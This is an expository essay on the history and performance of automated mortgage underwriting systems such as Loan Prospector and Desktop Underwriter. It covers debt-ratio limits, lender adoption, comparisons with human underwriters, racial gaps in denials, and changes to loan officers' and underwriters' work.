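The new treatment of debt could change the size of a loan considerably. Take a household that earns $5,000 a month before tax, pays $400 a month on other debts, and wants a 30-year mortgage at 8 percent. Ignore property taxes and insurance for the moment. The monthly payment on a loan is

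payment = loan × r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1),

where r is the monthly interest rate (0.08 / 12) and n is the number of payments (360). With these numbers, every $1,000 borrowed costs about $7.34 a month.

Under the 36 percent ceiling, the household can spend $1,800 a month on all its debts, which leaves $1,400 for the mortgage. The old 28 percent limit on housing costs also allows $1,400, enough for a loan of about $190,800. If a system accepts a total debt ratio of 45 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the household can spend $2,250 a month on all its debts, including $1,850 on the mortgage. It can then borrow about $252,100, almost a third more, on the same income.

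Taxes and insurance lower both amounts. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan use mid-1990s averages of 1.3 percent of the house's value a year for property tax and 0.45 percent for insurance. With those costs and a 20 percent down payment, the household could borrow about $153,000 at 36 percent and $202,000 at 45 percent, still a gain of close to a third.

LP sometimes went much further. Lenders in the 1994 pilot reported looser debt limits, and a 1996 newspaper column by Kenneth Harney described cases in which LP accepted ratios as high as 72 percent. At that level, the household in the example would owe $3,600 of its $5,000 monthly pre-tax income. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that in these early years LP generally accepted high ratios only from borrowers with offsetting strengths, such as a strong credit score, a large down payment or substantial savings.

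In 1996, Peter Mahoney and Peter Zorn of Freddie Mac wrote about Louise Beyler of Gainesville, Georgia, who was self-employed, earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a house for $105,500. The mortgage payments would take nearly 45 percent of her income, and many lenders would have refused her, but with automated underwriting she got approval in three days. Mahoney and Zorn were promoting Loan Prospector, so they had good reason to choose a sympathetic case. By 1999, though, both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were buying loans with high debt ratios made to a much wider range of borrowers.

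### Published guidelines and secret rules

Anyone could read the manual guidelines and program them into software. Bynum (1995), for example, described GECCO, a tool that checked loans against investors' and lenders' guidelines for resale. A lender that followed the published rules, by hand or with its own software, could predict fairly well whether Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac would buy a loan.

Freddie Mac did not publish LP's algorithm, so lenders learned what it would accept by submitting loans. Competing software could copy the published 36 percent debt-to-income guideline, but it could not reproduce LP's assessment of a borrower at 50 percent. To sell such a loan to Freddie Mac based on an automated approval, a lender had to use LP. Lenders came to depend on DU in the same way once Fannie Mae replaced its manual guidelines with unpublished rules.

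The rules were also secret for a technical reason. They involved interactions between many facts, and software let thousands of lenders apply them without anyone writing them out as guidelines a person could follow. Freddie Mac did, however, give manual underwriters a simplified version. In July 1995, its head of risk management, Michael Stamper, wrote to the lenders it dealt with, recommending a basic review for borrowers with FICO scores above 660, a fuller one for scores from 620 to 660, and particular caution below 620. A score of 720 or more, if the underwriter confirmed the excellent credit behind it, could make up for a debt ratio somewhat above the usual limit. Fannie Mae recommended the same cutoffs within a few months. Looser debt limits therefore applied to some manually underwritten loans too, but the underwriter still had to justify the higher ratio.

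Borrowers and brokers grew frustrated at not knowing how the systems made decisions, and in mid-2000 the two companies disclosed a little. Freddie Mac named 14 factors that LP considered. The three most important were the borrower's total equity, the type of loan and the credit scores, and the debt-to-income ratio ranked below them. For DU, the property journalist Lew Sichelman listed ten factors, with the credit score as the most critical. "Payment shock", the difference between the new mortgage payment and the borrower's current housing payment, came last. Neither company published its weights, so brokers could learn from the lists which factors counted but not whether a particular client would pass.

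### When the systems came out

Sources disagree on the release dates, partly because some date the pilot, some the announcement and some the working product. Freddie Mac began testing LP with several lenders in early 1994. American Banker covered its general release in February 1995, and Fannie Mae announced DU that April, naming 19 lenders on its new systems. DU's builders date its first production release to June 1995. The later American Banker article on small lenders says that Freddie Mac introduced LP in November 1995, which conflicts with the newspaper's February report. LP was probably in limited use from 1994, with both systems becoming generally available in the first half of 1995.

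### Why lenders waited

In the first half of 1997, two years after the release, lenders were putting less than a quarter of eligible loans through either system.

Cost was one reason for lenders to hesitate. In November 1995, a Loan Prospector (LP) approval cost about $400 a loan. Fannie Mae charged slightly less per loan but added other fees that it did not disclose, so the full costs cannot be compared. Lenders also had to buy equipment and train staff. Freddie Mac claimed that LP cut closing costs by $300 to $650 a loan, but lenders who spoke to the trade press were less impressed. One said that, after licence and usage fees, LP did not seem to save any money, though both companies' systems could lower costs when loan volumes were volatile. In 1997, a representative of the lender InterFirst said, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective."

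The software was also hard to connect to lenders' other systems. Lenders had computerised one department at a time in the 1980s, so the program that took applications often could not exchange data with the one that managed the loans afterwards. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac then each introduced their own data format. In 1997, two writers in the trade magazine *Mortgage Banking* said that automated underwriting was not being used while the customer was still applying, when it would help most, partly because it was poorly integrated with lenders' back-office systems.

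Freddie Mac also would not accept DU decisions, and Fannie Mae would not accept LP decisions. A lender that wanted to offer a loan to both companies had to run it through both systems and pay both sets of fees, so most lenders chose one system or kept underwriting by hand. Those that chose a system usually picked the one run by the company that already bought most of their loans. Fleet Mortgage said it started with DU largely because it sold about 60 percent of its business to Fannie Mae. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan studied 27 early users and found that the main difference between LP and DU users was the share of loans they had previously sold to Freddie Mac. Adopting a system then strengthened a lender's relationship with that company, because switching buyers now meant switching software too.

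Lenders may also have found the time savings disappointing. Fannie Mae aimed to cut the time to process a mortgage from eight weeks to five days and the cost by $1,000. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared early users of LP and DU with similar lenders that had neither system, using home purchase loans from 1993 to 1996. The time from application to closing fell by 3.6 days more at LP's early users than at similar lenders, and by 3 days more at DU's. The time to deny an application fell by more, about 11 days for LP and 6 for DU. Getting an underwriting answer in four minutes did not speed up the title search or the appraisal, and buyers and sellers often chose a closing date to suit their own moves. Refinancing involves no seller and no move, and Foote and colleagues found that its processing time fell dramatically between 1995 and 1998. Their figures cover all lenders, however, so they cannot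 show how much of the fall came from automated underwriting.

### The 1998 boom and after

Falling interest rates changed the calculation. The refinancing boom of 1998 brought back the shortage of underwriters that had led Countrywide to build CLUES. A system that barely paid for itself in a quiet year was worth much more when the alternative was to hire and train people for a few months of work. Usage rose sharply, and it kept rising afterwards. The companies' annual reports give the share of the loans they bought that lenders had put through their systems:

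| Year | Fannie Mae loans through DU | Freddie Mac loans through LP |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 39% | 50% |
| 2000 | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 59% | 62% |
| 2002 | 60% | 60% |

Other figures from the period are less reliable. A Freddie Mac representative told a trade journal in 1999 that more than 75 percent of its purchases went through LP, but its annual report gave 50 percent. Pafenberg gives Fannie Mae's share for 1999 as 59 percent, but probably meant 2001. Fannie Mae told American Banker that lenders made about 10,000 DU transactions a month. National Mortgage News' *Fannie offers new version of DU* reported in 1998 that they made more than 30,000 submissions a day and would underwrite over two million loans that year. Growth is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the two counts may measure different things. At 30,000 a day, submissions would far exceed two million a year, which suggests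 that lenders often submitted the same loan several times.

Fannie Mae also credited automated underwriting with a 14 percent rise in productivity since 1995, measured as annual lending divided by the number of people working in mortgage banking. A refinancing boom would raise this measure even without automation, at least until lenders hired more staff.

The annual reports show usage levelling off at about 60 percent, well below the 80 to 85 percent that Freddie Mac had expected. This understates how common automation had become, because from the late 1990s both companies agreed to buy loans from some large lenders that used their own systems. Norwest, for example, agreed to sell only to Freddie Mac, which in return let it use another system instead of LP. Among larger community banks, which were less likely to have such deals, about 85 percent were using DU or LP in 2004. Before buying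 a loan that had not been through their software, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also ran it through themselves, so even loans approved by hand received an automated assessment.

By 2002, lenders were using automated systems to underwrite an estimated three-quarters of new American mortgages. A survey that Pafenberg cites found that 73 percent of lenders had LP and 69 percent had DU, so at least four in ten had both, despite the cost. Only 13 percent had CLUES, which Countrywide had started marketing to its rivals a decade earlier. In 2023, DU and LP were still the standard, used for about two-thirds of new mortgages.

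## Did the systems predict default better than human underwriters?

An underwriter who let an "accept" stand without studying the file was relying on the software's prediction about the borrower. This was reasonable if that prediction was better than the one the underwriter would have made. Freddie Mac had people and its software, LP, judge the same loans, and LP did far better. But Freddie Mac owned LP, and its own staff ran the test. The results were published only in 2000 and 2002, when LP was already in wide use, so the published results cannot have persuaded the early users.

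### Freddie Mac's test

In 1995, Freddie Mac bought about 1,000 mortgages from a major lender through its Affordable Gold programme. The lender's underwriters had approved them all by hand in 1993 and 1994. Freddie Mac's quality-control staff then found that the loans' risks fell outside the company's guidelines.

Foote and colleagues, drawing on an article that Straka published in 2000, report that Freddie Mac scored 700 of the loans on the Gold Measure Worksheet, the one-page scorecard, in a few hours. About half scored well enough to buy. Human underwriters then reviewed all 1,000 loans, which took six months. They also approved about half, but a substantially different half.

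Freddie Mac then tracked how the loans performed. Over the first three years, foreclosures were almost three times as common among the loans that failed the worksheet as among those that passed, and 30-day late payments were nine times as common. The loans that the underwriters approved performed almost exactly like the ones they rejected, and Straka wrote that the six-month review was "not much better (if better) than flipping coins".

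In 2002, Gates, Perry and Zorn published a second comparison, which ran the same loans through recreated 1995 and 2000 versions of LP. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003), a conference draft by three Freddie Mac employees, reprints the results. They show the share of borrowers in each group who had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001, divided by the share for the whole sample, so 1 is average and 2 is twice the average.

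| Who accepted the loan | Share of loans, LP 1995 | Delinquency, LP 1995 | Share of loans, LP 2000 | Delinquency, LP 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| LP only | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Underwriters only | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Neither | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

The 1995 version of LP and the underwriters disagreed about almost half of the loans, and when they did, LP was usually right. The loans that only LP accepted did as well as those both accepted, while the loans that only the underwriters accepted did about as badly as those both rejected.

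If 100 of the 1,000 loans had gone bad, the underwriters would have accepted about 515 loans, 53 of them bad. The 1995 version would have accepted about 448, 9 of them bad, and the 2000 version about 874, some 61 of them bad. The 2000 version would therefore have approved about 360 more borrowers than the underwriters, with roughly eight more bad loans.

The 2000 version accepted about 426 more loans than the 1995 version, and about 52 of those (12 percent) went bad, a slightly worse rate than for the sample as a whole. So the rise in approvals came partly from Freddie Mac's willingness to accept more risk, not only from better prediction. ALTA's *Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector® Celebrates 20 Million Loans* (2002), a timeline on a title-insurance trade site, records another such step in 2001, when Freddie Mac found that some loans on the border between prime and subprime had performed well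 for several years and adjusted LP to accept more. It expected about 1.5 million borrowers to benefit over the next five years.

The sample also put the underwriters at a disadvantage. An underwriter at the lender had already approved every loan in it, so it excluded the applicants whom almost any underwriter would refuse. A second underwriter looking for much the same things had little left to find. LP relied heavily on credit scores, which Freddie Mac did not recommend to lenders until 1995, so it probably used information that the first review had not. The test is good evidence that LP could find risks that underwriters had missed. It is weaker evidence about whether LP or underwriters would do better on unscreened applications, and all the loans came from one lender and one programme.

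The 1995 result deserves more weight than the 2000 one because Freddie Mac released the 1995 version before anyone knew how these loans would turn out. By 2000, its analysts had several more years of repayment records, perhaps including records of similar loans.

The result also casts doubt on the manual review that followed a "caution". In this sample, the underwriters would have approved about half of the loans that the 1995 version flagged, and those loans performed no better than the flagged loans they would have rejected. But the underwriters did not have LP's assessment, and they might have looked harder at a loan if they had known it had received a "caution".

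### Lower-income and minority borrowers

When the systems came out, many people feared they would shut out borrowers with unusual finances. Senator Carol Moseley Braun of Illinois asked both companies for written assurances that automated underwriting would be good for borrowers. Critics argued that a model built on past lending would perpetuate past inequities. They also worried that it would miss compensating factors an underwriter might credit.

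A 2002 study by Freddie Mac researchers Gates and colleagues found that the company's automated system, Loan Prospector (LP), predicted default more accurately than manual underwriting for both minority and non-minority families. It also found that acceptance rates rose with each new version, particularly for minority families. The researchers took the conventional loan applications within Freddie Mac's size limits that lenders had sent through LP in 2002 and ran them through older versions. The 1995 version would have accepted 51.8 percent of low- and moderate-income households, while the 2002 version accepted 83.4 percent. For better-off households, the 2002 figure was 90.3 percent.

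They also used loans made in 1996 and 1997 to test whether LP could rank these borrowers by risk. In low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods, 16.1 percent of the tenth of borrowers that LP ranked riskiest had fallen 90 days behind by the end of 2002, compared with about 0.1 percent of the tenth it ranked safest. However, the ranking came from the 2002 version of LP, which may have been built using information that wasn't available when the loans were made.

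The same draft also cites a less favourable 2002 study by Collins, Harvey and Nigro, which found that strictly applying a scoring model with only a few variables, such as income and enquiries from finance companies, led to more refusals of low- and moderate-income households. The result is a fair warning about crude scorecards, but LP weighed many more facts.

Freddie Mac's interest in the answer went beyond selling LP. Inside Mortgage Finance, a trade publication, thought the 2002 study could be pivotal in new class-action lawsuits against Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Department of Housing and Urban Development was investigating whether the systems had hurt minority homebuyers, and Inside Mortgage Finance reported that the Freddie Mac Foundation had sponsored a report in LP's favour. None of this makes the figures wrong, but Freddie Mac kept both the loan data and LP's formula private,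 which made it hard for outsiders to repeat the work.

Vanessa Perry, one of the 2002 authors, was much less optimistic in a later paper with Kirsten Martin. *Algorithms for All* (Perry and Martin, 2023) calls the evidence on whether digital tools expand mortgage credit to underserved communities "lacking and inconclusive at best". Its subject includes online lending and targeted advertising, so it is not a retraction of the LP results.

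Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that widely used credit scores predict default less precisely for historically underserved groups. This is mainly because these groups' credit records often contain too little information, which a better formula cannot fix.

### A randomised test with car loans

The best-designed comparison comes from car lending. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) examined one of the ten largest American car lenders, which introduced an automated system in 2013 and kept its human underwriters working beside it. The company assigned each application at random, with equal probability, to the software or to a person, so neither side started with easier borrowers. About 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

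In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues report that the software's loans were 1.6 percentage points, or 6.8 percent, less likely to default than the human-approved loans. These figures imply that nearly a quarter of the human-approved loans defaulted. The software's loans were also 10.2 percent more profitable, partly because their interest rates were about 0.44 percentage points higher.

On simple, low-risk car loans, underwriters and software performed about equally well. Underwriters did worse than the software on riskier loans and on those whose outcome was hard to predict. Mortgage lenders let software approve the easy files and gave the difficult ones to people. If the car-loan result also holds for mortgages, lenders were relying on underwriters for the loans where underwriters did worst compared with software.

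The car-loan result may not carry over to mortgages, because the car underwriters had a particular reason to make bad loans. They bid against other lenders for each loan, and the company put extra restrictions and a higher interest rate on borrowers who wanted more than 125 percent of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win a risky borrower's loan could keep the amount just below that line. The loans that people approved just below it did especially badly. After three years, the software's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points, or 38 percent, lower than the underwriters' loans. The underwriters may well have known that these borrowers were risky. A mortgage underwriter also had more time and many more documents than someone bidding on a car loan. Jansen and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Costello and colleagues, which found that human discretion slightly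 improved on a machine's recommendations.

*Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (Gao, Yi and Zhang, 2024) studied an FHA policy that moved some risky applicants from human to algorithmic review. Lenders extended more credit to these borrowers, and defaults did not rise. A policy change is weaker evidence than random assignment because other things could have changed at the same time, but this one affected the kind of applicant that lenders had thought most in need of a human underwriter.

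### Why the debt-to-income ratio predicted so little

LP often accepted debt-to-income ratios far above 36 percent, which would have been reckless if the ratio strongly predicted default. But researchers had doubted for decades that it did. A 1970 study of 13,000 mortgages by Herzog and Earley found that the size of the loan relative to the house's value predicted default well, but that the debt ratio had little effect. A 1996 Federal Reserve study by Avery and colleagues described the ratio as "at best, only weakly related to the likelihood of default" once the other facts about a loan were taken into account.

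Foote and colleagues explain this with the double-trigger model, in which a default usually requires both a shock to the borrower, such as a job loss or an illness, and a house worth less than the mortgage. A borrower who loses a job can sell the house and repay the loan if the house has kept its value. A borrower who owes more than the house is worth but still has a salary usually keeps paying, even when theory suggests walking away would be cheaper.

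A large down payment makes it less likely that the borrower will ever owe more than the house is worth. A high credit score may reflect a steady job or good savings, which make a shock less likely or easier to survive. The debt ratio on the day of the loan is a weaker predictor of either trigger. Suppose two borrowers each earn $5,000 a month, and one owes $1,800 a month (36 percent) while the other owes $2,250 (45 percent). If both lose 10 percent of their pay, their ratios rise to 40 and 50 percent. The first borrower is somewhat safer, but only while both keep their jobs. Foote and colleagues argue that individual incomes vary so much that a low starting ratio gives the lender little protection.

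This is why the finding justified looser limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among borrowers with the same credit scores and down payments, 2.0 percent of those below the limit default and 2.4 percent of those above it do. Refusing 1,000 borrowers above the limit would prevent 24 defaults and turn away 976 people who would have paid. A lender willing to accept the first group had little reason to refuse the second. Some of the people lenders refused would also soon have earned more. After 1994, homeownership rose sharply among 25- to 29-year-olds who had been to college but barely rose among those who had not. Foote and colleagues take this as a sign that the new rules mainly helped people with rising incomes buy sooner.

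One weakness in this argument is that the models learned from loans made while underwriters still enforced the old debt-to-income limit. A borrower with a ratio of 45 percent often needed a compensating factor to be approved, and some of those factors were not in the data. The high-ratio borrowers in the records may therefore have been safer than those who applied after the limit was removed. The records also contained few loans with ratios of 60 or 70 percent, so the models had little basis for judging them.

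The double-trigger model also shows how a system could rank borrowers correctly and still leave a lender with heavy losses. Suppose a system puts one borrower's risk of default at 1 percent and another's at 2 percent. If house prices then fall, fewer borrowers in trouble can sell, and the actual risks might be 5 and 10 percent. The second borrower is still twice as risky as the first, but the lender has lost five times as much as it expected. Freddie Mac's comparison with its underwriters could not reveal this problem because it measured each group against the sample average. The problem became much more serious in subprime lending before 2008.

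In a 2018 version of their paper, Foote, Loewenstein and Willen suggest that looser limits may have allowed the housing boom of the 2000s to grow by letting people who expected prices to rise borrow more. They do not think the new rules caused the boom, because average mortgages grew at all income levels, whereas looser income rules should have mattered most to people with low incomes.

### When the figures on the application were wrong

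The systems' predictions also depended on the figures people entered. Foote and colleagues cite research by Blackburn and Vermilyea, who compared the incomes that lenders reported on mortgages with the incomes that similar homebuyers gave in a government survey. In 2005 and 2006, the lenders' figures were about 15 to 20 percent too high. A household that earned $5,000 a month and had $2,250 in monthly debt payments would have a true debt-to-income ratio of 45 percent. If its application listed an income of $6,000, the system would calculate 37.5 percent.

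False figures also made it harder to improve the model. If the household defaulted, the records would show a default at a debt ratio of 37.5 percent, which would mislead analysts about the risk at 45 percent. Errors like this tend to make a factor look less important than it is. They are unlikely to explain the whole finding about debt ratios, since the early studies came long before the boom, but they are a reason to distrust estimates from the boom years.

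Fannie Mae faced this problem with DU. According to *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality* (Rahman, 2024), lenders had reported so many wrong incomes and left out so many second mortgages that Fannie Mae could not reliably relate debt ratios to repayment. It therefore added undisclosed requirements for applicants with ratios between 45 and 50 percent. Lenders' checks improved after the financial crisis. In April 2017, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae, told it to drop these requirements, and Fannie Mae did so in an update to DU that July.

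Before the update, DU failed to approve about half of the applications in this range, compared with about 10 percent of those with lower ratios. Afterwards the two rates were about the same. Rahman compared lending from 2014 to 2019 in counties where lenders relied heavily on DU and counties where they used it less, which had followed similar trends before the change. He estimates that the update raised the overall approval rate for conventional mortgages by about 2.3 percentage points, from about 73 percent.

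Borrowers with ratios of 45 to 50 percent were no more likely than those with lower ratios to fall behind within two years, even where unemployment rose the most. This suggests that the extra requirements had been keeping out people who would have paid, and that DU's statistical assessment was good enough once the figures were reliable. Rahman's study is a working paper, and two years is a short time in the life of a mortgage. But it provides evidence that the 1990s models lacked, on high-ratio borrowers whom a system had approved without special conditions.

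The update raised approvals less in counties with more loan officers per applicant, and more in counties where a larger share of lenders let borrowers complete the whole application without dealing with anyone. Rahman attributes this to loan officers' ability to collect information that DU did not have, or to help with a manual review when DU did not approve the loan. In counties with more loan officers, some of the borrowers whom the old version of DU had not approved were probably getting mortgages already.

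## What work was left to loan officers and underwriters?

DU and LP assessed the risk of a loan, and people still did almost everything else, from finding the customer to arranging the closing. Automation shortened the time between application and closing by only about four days, which Johnson and Tzur-Ilan take as a sign that the automated task was a modest part of the work. AmerUs, an early LP user, claimed to save six days. Fuster and colleagues found in 2019 that even lenders using a later technology, fully online applications, were only nine days faster on home purchases. Days are an imperfect measure of work, because a file can wait for an appraiser without anyone working on it.

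### What changed for the loan officer

With DU or LP, a loan officer could enter a couple's stated income and debts at the first meeting, order their credit reports and give them a result before they left, instead of weeks later. Suppose the couple earned $5,000 a month and their debt payments, including the new mortgage, would be $2,600 a month, or 52 percent of their income. If the result was a "caution", the officer could rerun the application with a smaller loan. Lowering the payments by $250 would bring the ratio down to 47 percent.

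This helped the officer to sell, because a customer who leaves with an approval, even a conditional one, has less reason to visit another lender. But the officer's own opinion of the customer counted for less. Under manual underwriting, an officer who knew that a customer's overtime was dependable could present that to the underwriter as a compensating factor. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) reproduces Fannie Mae's list of the factors that DU considers, which does not include the opinion of the person who met the borrower. The officer could still argue for a customer, but mostly when the system had sent the file to an underwriter.

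Bhutta and colleagues describe the loan officer's job by the late 2010s. The officer, or a website, suggests a type of loan, checks the customer's credit score and makes a first estimate from the income and savings the customer reports. The officer then helps with the application and the documents. The lender's underwriting department makes the final decision.

Loan officers can still discourage people from applying, a form of informal denial that worried bank examiners in the early 1990s. Bhutta and colleagues looked for it by comparing the number of credit checks mortgage lenders ran with the number of formal applications they received. People with low credit scores made far fewer applications per check, which suggests that lenders were discouraging them, but the pattern was much the same for white and minority borrowers. The credit checks covered only people who already had a mortgage,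 so the comparison provides little evidence about first-time buyers.

The officer's help with paperwork could also affect who got a loan. When lenders denied minority applicants whose finances resembled those of approved white applicants, they often gave unverified information or an incomplete application as the reason. In a survey of recent mortgage borrowers, Black borrowers were more likely than comparable white borrowers to report a delayed closing, and far more likely to report having to redo paperwork. Bhutta and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Frame and colleagues, which found that minority applicants were more likely to complete an application and get the loan when they worked with a minority loan officer, even though these officers had no authority to approve loans.

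### What changed for the underwriter

Underwriters stopped reading every file from beginning to end. When the system accepted a file, they checked that the documents supported the figures the loan officer had entered and that the loan met the conditions in the system's report. When the system referred a file to them, they reviewed it much as before.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that in 2018 and 2019, referred loans, which the automated system had not recommended, took about six days longer to close, perhaps because they needed a second round of underwriting. In the same years, applications that lenders ran through an automated system took four days longer on average than those they did not, and among denied applications the difference was 11 days. The software probably did not cause this second gap. Lenders may not bother to run a plainly hopeless application, so the quickest refusals end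 up among the files without a system result. The economists therefore prefer their comparison from the 1990s, when few lenders had the systems.

Automated approval spared underwriters much routine reading and gave them more time for difficult borrowers, but they lost most of their say over ordinary ones. They may also have lost a way of training new underwriters, who had fewer straightforward files to learn from.

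### How often lenders overrule the system

To measure how often lenders departed from a system's recommendation, Bhutta and colleagues used nearly 9 million applications for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages from 2018 and 2019. Lenders had run them through DU, LP (by then renamed Loan Product Advisor) or TOTAL, the FHA's scorecard. The lender and the system disagreed on 9 percent of the applications. Lenders denied 10 percent, while the systems withheld a full approval from 6 percent. Together, these figures imply roughly the following split for every 1,000 applications:

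| | Lender approved | Lender denied |
|---|---|---|
| System recommended approval | 875 | 65 |
| System did not recommend approval | 25 | 35 |

When lenders departed from the system's recommendations, they were usually stricter. But they approved about 25 of the 60 applications that the system had not recommended. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true number could be from about 18 to 32. Even at the low end, manual review gave these applicants about a 30% chance of approval.

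Many of the 65 denials had little to do with the underwriter judging the risk differently. The underwriter might have been unable to confirm the borrower's income, or the appraisal might have come in too low. Lenders also apply stricter rules of their own, called overlays, such as a higher minimum credit score, partly because they fear having to buy loans back.

DU, LP and TOTAL cannot use an applicant's race, but a lender that overrules them might bring back the bias that the Boston study found. In 2018 and 2019, lenders denied 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants, a difference that Bhutta and colleagues put at about 9 percentage points before rounding. The gap fell to 4.3 points when they compared applicants with the same system recommendation, and to 2 points when they also accounted for credit scores, debts, down payments, incomes and the choice of lender.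 For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the remaining gap was about 1 point. The Boston study had found a remaining gap of just over 8 points.

Bhutta and colleagues think that even the 2 points overstate discrimination. The automated systems were 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than white applicants who looked identical in the economists' data. Since the systems could not use race, the gap must have come from differences missing from that data, such as smaller savings. A lender with strict savings rules would then refuse more Black applicants without treating anyone differently by race. This explanation fits the pattern among the 100 largest lenders, where the unexplained gap was wider at those that were also strict with white applicants, and close to zero at the most lenient.

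The explanation fits Hispanic and Asian applicants less well, because the systems treated them almost exactly like white applicants with the same finances. Bhutta and colleagues also tested whether the gap was smaller at online lenders, where the borrower never meets anyone. For Black applicants it was about 2 points larger there, so prejudice in face-to-face meetings is unlikely to be the main cause. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo 2025) keeps the estimate of 1 to 2 points.

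### Did computers make originators redundant?

In about 1995, as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac prepared to release their systems, a column in American Banker argued that computers would gradually take over the work of mortgage originators, the people and firms that arrange loans, and reduce their incomes. Lenders would get pay and bank records directly from employers and banks. Software would ask the customer a few questions and suggest a loan, and investors could bid for the finished file on an electronic billboard. People would still handle "story" loans, for applicants with unusual credit histories or sources of income, and "story" homes, such as a house far too expensive for its neighbourhood. The column also doubted that a mortgage company would own the winning software, since it could as easily be part of a financial planning package.

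The forecast was roughly right about underwriting, where people ended up with the unusual files, but it was wrong about the middleman, at least at first. Pafenberg reports that mortgage brokers originated more than 65 percent of single-family loans in 2002. Cheaper computing had made it easier to split the work of finding the borrower, funding the loan and collecting the payments among separate firms. Brokers with access to DU or LP could also give customers an underwriting answer without employing an underwriter.

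Automation probably saved labour in these years. Mortgage Daily's *9.5 Million Loans Underwritten by Loan Prospector in 2003* (2004) reports that lenders originated three times as much in the refinancing boom of 2001 to 2003 as in an earlier boom, and that Freddie Mac credited automated underwriting with helping them cope. Freddie Mac had an interest in saying so, because Loan Prospector was its own product.

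The saving did not last. LoanLogics' *Underwriter Productivity Declines*, an undated post by a company that sells loan-checking software, cites figures from the Mortgage Bankers Association, the industry's trade group. At larger lenders, the number of loans each underwriter reviewed fell from about 165 a month to 33 in ten years. The association's *MBA Chart of the Week* also shows that productivity fell for more than a decade before levelling off. Underwriters at large lenders handled 29 applications a month in 2015 and 33 in 2016, and those at mid-size lenders handled 35 in 2016.

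Most of this decline happened after DU and LP were already common, so lenders needed more underwriters per loan despite having the software. LoanLogics blames new consumer-protection rules and the low standards that came before them. It claims that during the boom, many loans required so few documents that the underwriter had little to review except the appraisal. LoanLogics sells loan checks, so it benefits from this account, but the account is plausible. 165 loans a month is therefore a poor standard for judging later underwriters, because part of that speed came from skipping work.

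The cost of making a mortgage also rose, from about $4,376 in the third quarter of 2009 to $7,562 at the end of 2016, according to the association's data in Motley's (2017) testimony to Congress. The increase of nearly $3,200 was several times what Freddie Mac had once claimed LP would save. The cost per loan normally falls when lenders are busy, because they spread salaries and rent over more loans. Yet in the second quarter of 2015, when volume was the highest on record, the cost was $6,984, only $211 less than in the quarter before (HousingWire). The association wanted lighter regulation and had reason to stress rising costs, and these figures alone cannot show how much of the increase came from the rules.

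Pafenberg wrote in 2004 that automation let lenders move staff around more easily and turn fixed costs into variable ones. Lenders still struggled to match their staff to demand. By the end of 2013, new business at independent mortgage banks had fallen by more than a quarter in a year while their staff had grown by nearly a fifth, according to Mortgage Daily (2014). Their average profit per loan fell from $2,199 in 2012 to $1,242 in 2013, as National Mortgage Professional's *Indie Bankers' Profit-Per-Loan Down Nearly $1,000 Year-Over-Year in 2013* (2014) reported. The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2022, when the Mortgage Bankers Association expected the number of new loans to fall from 11.3 million to 6.7 million in one year. Its *MBA Chart of the Week July 8, 2002* (2022), whose title misprints the year, describes lenders adjusting their capacity. Three decades after Countrywide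 built CLUES to cope with a refinancing boom, interest rates still largely determined how many people a lender needed.

They affected pay as well. The average sales employee closed 5.2 loans in the last quarter of 2013, down from 11.1 a year earlier. An officer paid only by commission would have lost about half of their income if the loans were of similar size and the commission rate stayed the same. A swing like that is little evidence for or against the slow decline that the column predicted, which would show up only in a long record of originators' earnings.

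Lawmakers and regulators, meanwhile, treated loan origination as a job that would last. The SAFE Act of 2008 set national standards for licensing and registering originators, and later rules limited how lenders could pay them. Cunningham, a witness for the association, complained to Congress that state-by-state licensing produced inconsistent requirements. He also said that lenders were cutting production staff as business declined but hiring compliance staff in their place (HousingWire). In 2014, the association asked for uniform national testing of originators, including bank employees (Inside Mortgage Finance, *MBA Pushing for Expansion of LO Testing to Bank Employees*, 2014). Banks' competitors already had to have their loan officers tested.

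### Other ways to divide the work

Lenders elsewhere divide the work between people and software differently. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, draws on interviews about lending at German banks. Most of these banks still assess borrowers with fixed if-then rules, and few use AI that learns from data. The result is green, yellow or red. Green means approval, yellow sends the file to a risk analyst, who decides, and red means rejection, which is harsher than any result DU or LP can return.

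Front-desk staff at these banks advise customers and help them avoid errors on the application, but have no authority over clear cases. One adviser, René Stephan, recalled assuming that two parents on parental leave could not get a mortgage. He asked a caseworker, who told him to process the application manually. If he had not asked, they might never have had a review. HIIG objects to the phrase "human in the loop" because it suggests one person supervising a machine, while lending involves several people, none of whom sees the whole process. Some staff did not know whether their system used fixed rules or AI.

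*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese small-business lender that fully automated its loan decisions and then brought people back. Loan officers made the decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators then capped interest rates, so the system could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to make up for the risk. It rejected so many applicants that the company had trouble growing, and the company hired new loan officers to make the final decisions.

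The AI system now considers over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer reads its report, meets the applicant and a customer officer online for about half an hour, and decides. The economists examined about 18,500 loans that the officers approved in 2024. For 61 percent of them, the system had recommended a denial. Officers were also more generous on the terms:

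| Average per loan | AI recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
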